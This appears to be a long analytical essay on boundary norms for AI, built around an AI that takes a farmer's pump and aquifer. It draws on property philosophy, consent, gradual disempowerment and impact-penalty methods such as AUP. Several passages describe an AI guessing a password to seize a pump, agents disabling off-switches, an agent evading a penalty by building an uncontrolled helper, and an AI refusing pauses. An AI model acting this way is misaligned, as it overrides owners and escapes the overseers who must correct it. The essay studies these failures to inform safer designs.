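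The objection is powerful, but it applies to almost any arrangement, because if every reasonable alternative counts, somebody will be worse off than they might have been. Cohen accepts this and concludes that people should stop judging economic systems by a Lockean test. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else* uses the proviso to argue that nobody has ever succeeded in appropriating a natural resource. If so, the AI has no title to the aquifer and Bea has no title to her field.

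### Equal shares and no conditions at all

Left-libertarians believe that people own themselves but that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. Michael Otsuka would let someone take unowned resources only if enough remains for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Peter Vallentyne would let someone take more if they pay others the competitive value of the excess, perhaps as a regular rent. In *Peter Vallentyne's Reply to Eric Mack* (2013), he suggests that an auction or a suitable free market could set this value, which excludes any improvements.

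Other libertarians impose no such condition. According to a Liberty Matters (2013) discussion, Jan Narveson holds that staking a claim to a thing or mixing one's labour with it is enough to acquire it. The verdicts below assume that nobody, including Bea, already had a right to the groundwater.

| May the AI keep its wells? | Plenty of water remains | Bea's pump runs dry | Her pump runs dry, but the AI replaces her water |
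|---|---|---|---|
| No proviso | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Locke | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Nozick, demanding reading | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joint ownership | If the valley agrees | If the valley agrees | If the valley agrees |
| Equal shares, with payment | If it pays for any excess | If it pays for any excess | If it pays for any excess |

Equal-share views can permit some takings that Nozick's proviso forbids. Suppose 100 households are entitled to equal shares of the aquifer, and the AI takes only its own household's share, but from a well right beside Bea's. On an equal-share view the AI owes no rent, even though Bea's pump runs dry. Vallentyne can avoid this result because he also requires takings to satisfy Nozick's proviso, though he doesn't think that is sufficient.

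An AI might also try to avoid all these conditions by pumping the water without claiming to own the aquifer. Philosophers usually apply the proviso only to appropriation, although Vallentyne finds it plausible that the proviso covers mere use as well. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* leaves open whether users owe compensation. A norm for AI would need to cover use, because the pumped water is unavailable to Bea whether or not the AI claims the aquifer.

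### Does working on a thing make it part of the worker?

Locke's argument begins with a person and ends with more things belonging to that person, so it seems similar to the idea of a self that grows to include whatever it controls. He writes that the fruit or venison that feeds a man must be "a part of him" before it can do him any good. An AI designer might therefore hope to cite Locke to support the claim that the wells belong to the AI because they respond to it.

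But Locke takes the person's boundary as given and asks what that person may own. In his account, a person comes to own something by labouring on it when nobody else owns it. An agent can gain control of something without labouring on it, and even if someone else owns it. Vallentyne observes that washing the windows of someone else's Cadillac gives a person no right to the car. Guessing Bea's password may take far more work, but it gives the agent no right to her pump, because she already owned it.

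Labour and control can also belong to different parties. Locke counts the turf his servant has cut and the grass his horse has bitten as his own property. By analogy, the wells an AI drills might belong to the farmer who runs the AI, and not to the AI. To claim the wells for itself, the AI would first have to show that it owns its own labour.

Even Locke's step from labour to ownership is doubtful. Nozick asks why mixing what I own with what I don't own isn't a way of losing what I own instead of gaining what I don't. He imagines pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea so that it spreads evenly, and asks whether he now owns the sea or has just wasted his juice.

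A defender of control could reply that the juice gives Nozick no power over the sea. So suppose he instead pours in tiny machines that raise and lower the tides at his command. The sea now responds to him much as his arm does. He can do far more to the people who fish there, which would help him enforce a claim to the sea, but they have no more reason to accept that claim than they did before.

Nozick also asks how much of Mars an astronaut would own after clearing a small patch. The answer isn't obvious if ownership is based on labour. Basing it on control would make the answer clearer but worrying, because an agent with a single deep well that can raise or lower the water table throughout the valley might count as controlling the whole aquifer.

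Cohen explains why it matters whether the wells become the AI's property or part of its self. He finds it plausible that a person alone should decide what happens to their arm simply because it is their arm, but he sees no such connection between a person and anything in the outside world. If an AI could make an aquifer part of itself by controlling it, it would claim for the water the strong protection that people normally give to bodies, and closing one of its wells would look like an injury instead of a dispute about water.

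### Widening the boundary instead

Perhaps the simplest solution is to extend Bea's boundary to include her livelihood. Lakin's idea of extending membranes to property would be a start. One commenter went further, saying that their own membranes covered the things they cared about and anything that affected their survival. On that view, Bea's boundary would include the groundwater, and the AI's wells would cross it.

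But everyone else in the valley needs the same water. If 50 households each include the aquifer in their boundary, every bucket that one household draws crosses the other 49 boundaries. If each household draws one bucket a day, that makes 2,450 crossings a day. Lakin's critic predicted this kind of overlap and concluded that people would have to rely on implied consent to decide which crossings were acceptable, so the membrane would no longer be "doing any work".

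Another participant agreed that somebody must work out a being's implied rules about acceptable interactions, but thought the answer would still need boundaries. That may be right, because the rules have to specify whom they protect. A narrow boundary can do that, even if it can't determine how much water each person may take.

In *The Point of Self-Ownership* (2015), the philosopher David Sobel describes much the same difficulty for libertarians who give people very strong rights over their bodies and property. If any unwanted effect on what someone owns is a serious wrong, nobody may kick up dust that lands on a neighbour or fly a plane overhead. Such strong rights would leave everyone unable to do much with their own life, which Sobel and others compare to being hog-tied.

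Eric Mack, another philosopher, replies that rights exist to let people live their own lives, so rights must leave enough elbow room for ordinary activity. He would allow minor unintended crossings, such as raising dust, because people can't live without them. He would still forbid minor deliberate ones, such as stealing a pin, which people can easily avoid. His view would let each household in the valley draw a bucket of water.

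Sobel finds Mack's treatment of intention elegant but doubts that it leaves everyone's rights inviolable. People with asthma and factory owners may both need some elbow room but disagree about how much pollution to allow. Any level will leave some people with less freedom than another level would. Mack could avoid such trade-offs by protecting only the choices that people are entitled to make, but then he would be using rights to explain rights. A boundary that included whatever water Bea was rightfully owed would be circular in the same way, because the boundary is supposed to determine what she is owed.

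Sobel also asks whether an allowance for minor harms would let someone pollute heavily by restarting a generator every half-hour. A yearly limit would help, and would also stop the AI from treating each new well as a separate, minor effect. It seems better to keep Bea's boundary fairly narrow and adopt a separate rule for shared resources that limits the AI's total use.

### When one taker can outwork everyone

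Locke thought that nature limited acquisition, because no man could appropriate everything through his labour or consume more than a small part of it. Money had already weakened the limit set by consumption, since it doesn't spoil and so lets people accumulate more than they can use. An AI that can run thousands of drilling machines at once would weaken the limit set by labour. Nozick wonders whether people would have a lesser claim to things they made without effort, which matters if part of the case for rewarding labour is that it is unpleasant.

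Nozick's proviso becomes easier to meet as the taker becomes more productive. Suppose that draining the aquifer would cost each of 100 households 10 units a year, or 1,000 in total. A farmer who could earn 500 a year from the water couldn't afford to compensate them, so he couldn't drain it under the proviso. An AI that could earn a million a year would owe only the 1,000 and keep the rest. The households would be no worse off than before, but they would depend on payments from an agent that was growing much richer than they were.

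Nozick also thought his proviso would almost never matter, because the price of a scarce thing rises as one buyer acquires more of it. But he allowed that someone might avoid this by making secret bids to all the owners at once. A well-funded AI with many instances could do that in minutes. And if its crops became so cheap that Bea couldn't sell hers, the proviso wouldn't protect her, because he doesn't count losses from competition.

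One of Nozick's less famous examples offers more protection. Someone finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this deprives nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have, so Nozick suggests limiting the finder's right. If the valley's farmers could have reached the deep water in twenty years, the AI's right to it might expire then. This limit could matter a great deal for an AI that reaches nearly everything first, although the expiry date would be hard to estimate if people stopped looking once the AI had got there.

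Equal-share views have a different weakness, because the rent that residents share depends on what other bidders would pay. If the AI could earn 1,000 a year from the deep water and the next-best user could earn only 5, the AI might win an auction with a rent of little more than 5. If a second AI could earn almost as much as the first, the rent might rise to nearly 1,000. The residents' income would also depend on who counts as a person with a share. If a valley with 100 residents also gave equal shares to 900 copies of the AI, the residents would get a tenth of the total.

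A rule that weighs benefits against harms can fail too. Sobel considers one that would allow an infringement only if society gains at least 25 times what the victim loses, though he doesn't think it is the correct view. If Bea loses 1,000 when her water is taken, a neighbour could rarely produce a benefit of 25,000 by taking it, but a sufficiently productive AI might do so routinely. Elbow room would also become one-sided. Neighbours who raise about the same amount of dust all gain from tolerating each other's dust, but Bea gains little from mutual tolerance if the AI runs a million machines and she runs one.

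Joint ownership is the exception, because Bea's power to refuse becomes more valuable as the AI becomes more productive. If the AI needs the valley's permission to drill, the residents can ask for a large part of what it expects to earn. Cohen sees a serious problem with requiring such permission from people. They can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so someone who always needs the community's permission hardly owns themselves. That problem seems much smaller for an AI whose designers already want it to ask before it expands. The valley could require the AI to get permission for new wells while letting Bea and her neighbours keep drawing water as before.

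## When does consent make it legitimate to take over another's tools or powers?

Under joint ownership, the valley's residents could agree to let the AI drill. Bea could also hand over her pump to the AI. Most people would then see nothing wrong with the AI running it, and a workable boundary norm has to allow this.

davidad's "boundary protocols", which he couldn't yet formalise, were meant for cases of agreement like this. Without them, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting out a tumour, whatever the patient said. That matters because davidad wants boundaries to express rules against harming people, against disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding them from cooperation. A protector that blocks the surgeon breaks the rule about autonomy, and probably the one about harm as well.

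Critch's example of an electrician suggests how much such a protocol would have to contain. A homeowner normally controls how the outside world affects her home. When she lets an electrician in, he may affect it only through the repairs she agreed to. He may not sneak into the living room to unplug a heater, even to prevent an electrical fault. He also may not rig her broken thermostat to send an email from her account, even one that only asks her mother to bring wire cutters. But if he overhears her discussing a television series and makes a joke about it, she has no reason to complain to his firm.

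Critch calls an agent that works like this a "scoped consequentialist". It looks for effective ways to reach a goal, but only within an agreed scope, which can limit what it thinks about as well as what it does. For example, if an AI runs Bea's pump for her, working out how much she would pay to get the pump back might be outside its scope.

This explains how a permission limits an agent, but not what makes the permission valid. In Critch's formal test, whether there is a violation depends on whether Bea's own decision rule led her to open her boundary, and it could have done so even if the AI had lied to her. Lakin observes that consent often fails to excuse a violation, but doesn't work out when.

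### Four ways to hand over a pump

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes how doctors moved during the twentieth century from an ethos of "doctor knows best" to one that puts patients in charge of their own care. In response to the cruelty of Nazi experiments, the Nuremberg Code made the subject's voluntary consent essential in research.

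According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, to give valid consent a person must be competent, act voluntarily and understand what she is authorising. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, adds scope, meaning which actions the consent permits. If a permission lasts for some time, it also matters whether she can withdraw it. The table assumes that Bea is competent and applies the other conditions to four ways she might hand over her pump.

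| Bea hands over the pump | Information | Real alternative | Scope | Power to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a day | She knows what the AI will do | She can ask a neighbour | Watering her field that day | She can change the password |
| For good | Nobody knows how the AI will use it in ten years | She can keep it | Anything an owner may do | None, but she can buy another pump |
| For good, after the AI has bought every other pump | As above | She can refuse, but only while her pump lasts | As above | None, and only the AI has pumps to sell |
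| On the AI's advice | She knows what the AI chose to tell her | She may have some that the AI didn't mention | Whatever the AI proposed | She may ask the AI whether to use it |

Lending the pump for a day is mostly harmless, but the pump's records may reveal when Bea is away and how close she is to losing her crop. If the AI copies those records to use in a later negotiation, it goes beyond what she agreed to, much like the electrician who sends emails.

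Giving up the pump for good isn't suspicious in itself. People sell pumps every day, and buyers couldn't plan if sellers could take them back whenever they liked. As long as Bea can buy another pump, she has lost an object but kept the ability to water her field.

That changes once the AI owns all the other pumps. Nobody has threatened Bea, and she may be delighted with the price. Whether the AI's proposal counts as an offer or a threat depends on the baseline it is compared with. Either way, her position is worse than her neighbours' was when they sold, because their sales, which she never agreed to, removed her alternatives.

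### Advice from whoever stands to gain

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that if people may do something, others must generally be free to advise them to do it. He was unsure only about advisers who profit from their advice, such as the keeper of a gambling house, and he left that question open. An AI that advises Bea on irrigation and also wants her pump has a similar stake in the advice it gives.

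Mill preferred precautions that leave the choice with the buyer. He thought the law could require sellers of poison to label it, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. He also approved of requiring signatures and witnesses for contracts, which make it harder to fake an agreement or hide circumstances that would invalidate it. For the pump, the valley's residents could require the AI to disclose what it stands to gain, and require a witness who doesn't rely on the AI for advice.

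These precautions work less well if the AI has changed what Bea wants. Critch considers letting someone else change your preferences a profound vulnerability, and one way of opening a boundary. Bayes' theorem is a standard for revising beliefs in light of new evidence, but he sees no equally clear standard for revising preferences. He doesn't think such changes are always bad, since people cooperate more easily when they come to want the same things. But if Bea stopped valuing running her own farm after a year of talking to the AI, a witness to the sale would have no agreed way to tell whether anything had gone wrong.

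In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to find ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what users did next. Still, if people can be pleased with an exchange they later disown, Bea's satisfaction on the day she signs is weak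 evidence that her consent was good.

Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself. Someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but is no less able to act on their values. Bea might likewise forget how to set a pump timer and be no worse off, as long as something she can rely on has replaced the skill.

### When everyone agrees and nobody can leave

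Even if every handover in the valley meets all of these conditions, the result can be bad. In the commenter's story, the AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can't run it, and then stops. The commenter doubted that any single rule about boundaries could rule out such cases. Lakin replied that breaking a promise of support is theft. This applies once the AI stops, but by then nobody can make it keep its promise. And if the AI does keep its promise, it does nothing wrong by Lakin's standard, even though people depend on it completely.

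A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A hundred farmers each pay 20 a year to run a pump, including a visit from the local mechanic. The mechanic needs at least 40 customers to stay in business. The AI offers to run anyone's pump for 15 a year. If the mechanic closes, farmers who still run their own pumps will have to bring in someone from the city, raising their costs to 50 a year.

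The first 60 farmers to accept save 5 each, and only the mechanic loses, because the business has fewer customers. When the next farmer accepts, the mechanic is left with 39 customers and the business closes. The AI can then raise its fee to nearly 50 for everybody, including the farmers who accepted years ago.

Better information wouldn't necessarily prevent this. If fewer than 60 of the others accept, the mechanic will survive whatever Bea does, so she saves 5 by accepting. If more than 60 accept, the mechanic will close whatever she does, so she might as well take the saving while it lasts. Her decision affects the outcome only if exactly 60 others accept. So all hundred farmers could understand the situation perfectly, consent freely, and still lose their only alternative.

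The farmers could avoid this by acting together. If the mechanic earns 10 a year from each customer, 40 customers bring in 400, and the hundred farmers could replace that income by each paying a retainer of 4. Each farmer would then keep only 1 of the 5 saved by using the AI, and would be tempted to let the others pay.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that something similar could happen to whole societies. People influence economies, cultures and governments deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems need human workers, customers, soldiers and officials. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than the deliberate influence, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

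Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US GDP for over a century, and workers spend much of that money on things they want. If AI does the work, the money will no longer go mainly to workers, and producers will have less reason to supply what people want. Companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. This shift can begin before AI can do the work, because people who expect AI to take a job stop training for it, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

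Governments also rely on people, including taxpayers and the police and soldiers who may refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government can become less responsive when it depends less on its citizens' work, as "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue, show. In culture, a harmful ideology has always needed living followers, so a movement that destroyed its own supporters tended to die out. If AIs can spread an ideology by themselves, this limit no longer applies.

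Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another often just moves the problem. For example, if AI takes most jobs, the government could tax AI profits to pay everyone an income. That would solve the immediate economic problem, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living just when it no longer depended on them for taxes.

The outcome could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but decide less and less about where society is going. It could also be absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Neither requires the AIs to plan a takeover, and each AI could be doing exactly what its user asked. Competition would push many people into these choices, so the process wouldn't be purely voluntary.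 But most of the steps could be ordinary purchases, hires and policy decisions, and there is no obvious reason for a boundary norm to forbid them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several countermeasures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and limits on what AIs may own. They expect most of these to be stopgaps. Each gives up some of the value AI could produce, so companies and countries will want to get around it, much as each farmer will want to avoid paying the mechanic's retainer. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

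Later papers develop parts of the argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that the decline starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It also says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are better examples of relative disempowerment, since many of their citizens live well but have little say over their government.

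Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, disagree about it and organise, so Jedlička thinks scenarios without serious social conflict are unlikely to come true as written. In the valley, the farmers might see the mechanic losing customers and form a cooperative long before the business closed.

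This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, but people may respond too late. They often organise after they feel a loss, and in the model each farmer notices only a saving until the mechanic has gone. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-powered policing to help governments stop protests before they have any effect.

### A master who never interferes

Suppose instead that the AI never raises its fee, and that for the next hundred years it runs every pump in the valley as the farmers ask. It isn't obvious that the AI has wronged anyone.

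On one common view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices, so a power to interfere that is never used doesn't make them less free. This is the closest of the standard views to the boundary norm, which also counts actual crossings. Republican political philosophers, whose leading contemporary theorist is Philip Pettit, disagree. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices at will and with impunity, even if it never does. Pettit writes that freedom requires open doors and also "no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no consequence for doing so.

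The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard examples of why freedom seems to be more than the absence of interference. A slave who learns his master's moods and stays on his good side suffers less and less interference, but it seems wrong to say he is becoming freer. In the second example, a colony mostly neglected by its empire wins independence and elects a government that passes more laws than the empire did. The former colonists now experience more interference, but few people would say they were freer before.

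Bea could face a similar pair of cases. In the first, the AI has the only password to her pump and always does what she asks. In the second, she has a working password, but on about ten frosty nights a year the AI overrides her to protect the pipes, under a rule that she agreed to and can cancel. Anyone who counts interferences will prefer the first case. So will anyone who uses Critch's formula, because a pump that always follows Bea's commands shows no infiltration, whoever holds the password. A republican will prefer the second case, because Bea can stop the AI.

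So the boundary norm may have to take account of what an AI could do, as well as what it does. The philosopher William D'Alessandro recommended to Critch and davidad the republican debate about interference and domination, which he thought any approach like theirs would have to address. He also told them that their approach had much in common with the libertarian tradition since Nozick, and urged people interested in boundaries to read that literature before reinventing it.

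The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's view to superintelligent AI, arguing that even a friendly one would dominate people because they couldn't stop it if it changed its mind. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that people should want the best amount of freedom rather than as much as possible. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. An AI could prevent this only if it could overrule people. Luck's view leaves room for an agent that overrules people only for the right reasons, though Luck isn't confident that a real AI would be such an agent.

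The example shows that domination can be worth the harm it does. But it supports only a power to prevent atrocities, and an AI doesn't need to control Bea's pump to prevent them.

Hamilton discusses a more optimistic argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, that government by algorithm could reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own and removes the discretion and bad moods of human officials. They add that citizens must still be able to challenge its decisions. Their argument seems to suit a fixed formula for loan applications better than an AI agent that makes plans and has considerable discretion.

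### Which kinds of dependence are acceptable?

Depending on others is not always wrong, since almost all cooperation involves it. Patients depend on surgeons, and city residents depend on farmers they will never meet. Bea already depended on the mechanic before the AI arrived. William Paley complained in 1785 about definitions of liberty that demand something "unattainable in experience", and his complaint would also apply to a definition that required people to need nothing from each other.

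Republicans mostly avoid it by objecting only to power that nobody controls. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she begs for a drink at midnight, Bob refuses. He interferes with her but doesn't dominate her, because he is following her instructions and has to answer to her. Bea could lend her pump on the same terms. So a withdrawal of consent doesn't have to take effect instantly.

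But Andrea can probably get her keys back from Bob if he breaks the agreement. She can complain to their friends or call a locksmith. If the AI refuses to return the pump, Bea's 24 hours' notice helps her only if somebody can make the AI comply.

Critics also say that non-domination is just an obscure name for being secure against interference. Republicans answer that you can become more secure by making your master kinder or by reducing his power over you, and they want the latter. AI developers face much the same choice. They can train an AI to be benevolent, make sure that someone can overrule it, or try to do both.

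The Stanford entry accepts that freedom from domination is one good among several. Parents have much unchecked power over young children. Giving children some legal rights was clearly an improvement, but removing all of that power would destroy family life. The entry also observes that people who can't otherwise meet their basic needs may submit to an exploitative employer. A public water supply that the AI didn't control would therefore make Bea's consent more meaningful, because she could refuse the AI's terms without going thirsty.

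*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also distinguishes dependence from disempowerment. It counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The valley could test for this by running its pumps without the AI for a week every spring. If the crops survive, the residents depend on the AI mainly for convenience. If nobody can find the manual valves, the residents discover the problem while the AI is still willing to resume running the pumps.

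### Agreements that nobody can make

Mill thought that even a fully informed adult couldn't validly agree to sell themselves into slavery. Most countries refuse to enforce such a contract, and he defended this without abandoning his general respect for people's choices. He wrote that freedom cannot require that a person "should be free not to be free". We normally leave people alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that the result is good for them, or at least bearable. But someone who sells themselves into slavery gives up every later choice. If they are still enslaved ten years later, this is no evidence that they want to be, because they can't leave.

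He said that these reasons apply far more widely, but that the necessities of life limit them, since people constantly have to accept some restrictions on what they can do later. Selling a pump is plainly an ordinary restriction of this kind. A contract that gave the AI permanent control of all the valley's water, with no review and no other supply, would be much closer to slavery. If the residents went ten years under it without complaining, nobody could tell whether they were content or had no alternative.

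Mill's slave signs a single contract whose effect is obvious from the start, whereas the farmers sign as many as a hundred, none of which looks like a contract of slavery. A court applying Mill's argument couldn't sensibly cancel the sixty-first agreement and uphold the first sixty, since they all have the same terms and the farmers signed them for the same reason. It would have to limit the total instead, perhaps by requiring that residents always run at least 40 of the pumps themselves.

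## Can an agent's growth be limited directly?

If the valley's residents must always run at least 40 of its hundred pumps, the AI can never run more than 60. This rule limits the AI's own size, and people can apply it without locating Bea's boundary or finding out how she came to hand over her pump. AI researchers have tried several ways of building such limits into an agent. Permissions limit agents in a similar way in products people already use.

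### A penalty for becoming more able

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue, and penalises any action that changes how well it *could* pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

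$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect for extra goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in situation $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent maximises

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward for its real task and $\lambda$ determines how much the penalty matters.

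Suppose the irrigation AI has three extra goals: a wet farm, a wet field for Bea, and a dry field for Bea. If it does nothing, it could expect 8, 2 and 2 from them. If it guesses Bea's password and takes the pump, it could expect 8, 8 and 8. The changes add up to a penalty of 12, which becomes 1 when divided by the original total of 12. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, the AI loses 0.67 for taking the pump, so it will leave the pump alone unless the pump is worth more than that to its task.

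Krakovna's reachability penalty counts only losses, so it would be zero here. Turner and colleagues also count gains because an agent that escapes an imminent shutdown becomes more able to do almost anything, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalize the escape.

AUP penalizes the AI just as much if Bea gives it the password before a holiday. That may suit a designer who doesn't trust anyone to tell legitimate growth from theft, but it discourages the AI from accepting control of a pump that its owner wants it to run.

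Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated extra goals. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, returning a rescued vase to a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet that was already moving. A version that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests, but a version that penalised only losses disabled the off-switch.

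A version that couldn't plan ahead also disabled its off switch, but for a different reason. Suppose the only extra goal is to stay switched on, and each step's reward counts for 0.996 times as much as the previous step's. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 to this goal, and doing nothing for one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is the difference between them, which is only 1, even though an agent that kept doing nothing would soon be switched off. The planning version avoided this mistake because it compared what would happen if the agent did nothing for several more steps after each choice.

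Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports conservative behaviour in more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by simple rules.

### An agent that builds another agent

AUP measures only what one agent can do, so the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by building a second one. Critics illustrated this with a robot in a long corridor lined with teleporters. Reaching a teleporter would make the robot very powerful, so the penalty keeps it a couple of squares away. But the robot can build a second robot from nearby parts without moving any closer. It then does nothing forever, which incurs no penalty under a stepwise inaction baseline, while the second robot walks to the teleporter.

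This loophole also exists when an agent's self is defined by what it controls. If the first robot could still give the second one orders, the second robot's powers would count as the first's, and the penalty could rise. The first robot can avoid this by giving up control, because the second then counts as a separate agent and the first has hardly grown. The irrigation AI could likewise release a program that collects pumps and takes no further orders. Bea would still lose her pump, even though the AI's measured size would barely change.

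Penalising lost ability as well makes the trick harder, because a robot that gives away its legs loses ability. But a clever builder can program the second robot to help or hinder the first just enough to keep the first robot's measured ability constant.

A later version of AUP dropped the extra goals and penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve its real task. This is appealing because an agent usually wants power for the sake of its task, and can't easily gain power without becoming better at the task. But an agent could still avoid the penalty by timing the construction of a helper so that pausing for a step and carrying on always looked equally good. This loophole seems hard to close because an agent that can restrict its own future actions can also change the quantity that the formula measures. Critics also objected that this version no longer discouraged ordinary side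 effects such as broken vases.

The more recent *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives AUP a smaller role. It combines five objectives, weighted so that each outranks the ones after it: defer to a human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact in roughly the AUP sense, and do the task well. Nayebi proves that in a one-step game the best policy is to wait for the human's decision and leave the switch alone. For longer tasks, including those where the agent creates other agents, he proves an upper limit on the probability of a violation, provided the agent has learned the objectives accurately enough and plans well enough. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will stay safe after someone has hacked it.

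In the valley, the farmer would be the human in Nayebi's game, and deferring to him doesn't protect Bea if he wants her pump. The designer could include her interests in the low-impact objective, but that objective ranks below deference.

### A goal and a scope

AUP penalizes growth, but the AI will still grow if the reward outweighs the penalty. If Bea's pump is worth 0.5 to the AI's task, the AI leaves it alone, but if it is worth 5, the AI takes it. The designer can raise $\lambda$ to strengthen the penalty, but this also discourages useful work. In the grid worlds, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished by reaching its goal.

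Critch's scoped consequentialism, which he illustrated with the electrician, is instead meant to keep the agent's goal separate from its scope. He thinks combining them into one objective would be a mistake, because a scope constrains how the agent reaches an outcome, sometimes including what it thinks about, as well as the outcome itself. If the AI's scope is limited to the farm's own pumps, a larger harvest wouldn't justify accessing Bea's.

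The limit on thinking is unusual. An AI that works out Bea's likely passwords but doesn't use them has stayed within its scope of action, but a single bad instruction could now lead it to take control of her pump. A designer would reasonably prefer that it had never started working them out. Yet the AI has to think about Bea's pump to some extent to avoid draining her well. Its scope would have to let it consider how its actions affect her but not how to control her, and predicting what she will do helps with both.

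Critch explains scopes by example and hopes that progress on defining boundaries will help to define scopes too. He also links boundaries to the problems of getting AI systems to do no more than they need to and limiting their side effects. He suggests that "enough" will usually mean enough to keep some living system working, and that "too much" will often mean violating the boundaries of another. On this view, Bea's boundary helps to set the limit on the AI's size, so the limit can't replace knowing where her boundary is.

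### Making human power the objective

A designer could also leave the AI's size alone and have it protect other people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe an AI with no task of its own beyond this. It doesn't try to learn what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals that a person $h$ might have and estimates the probability $V_h(g)$ that they would achieve each goal $g$ if they pursued it. The person's power, in bits, is

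$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_g V_h(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Setting $\zeta$ above 1 rewards reliability. Suppose Bea has two possible goals for tonight, a wet field and a dry one, and $\zeta$ is 2.

| Who decides about the water | Chance of a wet field if she wants one | Chance of a dry field if she wants one | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bea, with a reliable pump | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The AI, which always waters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
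| A coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The AI, which would obey her but has promised nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The last row follows from how Heitzig and Potham model people. Bea acts as though the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Without a promise, asking for water seems as useless to her as asking for none, so she chooses at random, and the AI carries out a request unrelated to what she wants. If the AI first commits to obeying her, her power rises to one bit. The AI therefore has an incentive to make promises, which partly answers the republican objection to a master who merely happens to be kind. But the model assumes that the AI keeps every commitment, and nothing in the valley guarantees that it will.

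To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that gives extra weight to whoever has least. In one version, the AI tries to minimize the sum of $1/2^{W_h}$ over everyone, where $W_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits. If Bea has 0 bits and her neighbour has 3, their terms are 1 and 1/8. Taking one bit from Bea raises her term to 2, which adds 1 to the sum. Making the neighbour more powerful can lower the sum by at most 1/8, so no gain to the neighbour can offset Bea's loss.

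The AI maximises this only "softly", meaning it chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one. Heitzig and Potham use soft maximisation to reduce the danger of an AI pursuing a flawed measure to extremes.

An AI like this could still become very large, as long as its growth increased people's power or protected the AI's ability to help them. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might sometimes refuse to be paused and might redistribute power between people. If a rich farmer had six pumps and Bea had none, moving one to her field could improve the AI's score even if the farmer objected. Under the boundary norm, that would be a crossing, however much good it did.

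*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses the same framework and adopts the principle that total power must be an aggregate of individuals' power. A village or company then adds to the total only through what its members can do, so an AI couldn't justify weakening Bea by saying that the valley as a whole had become more powerful.

### Helping one person at another's expense

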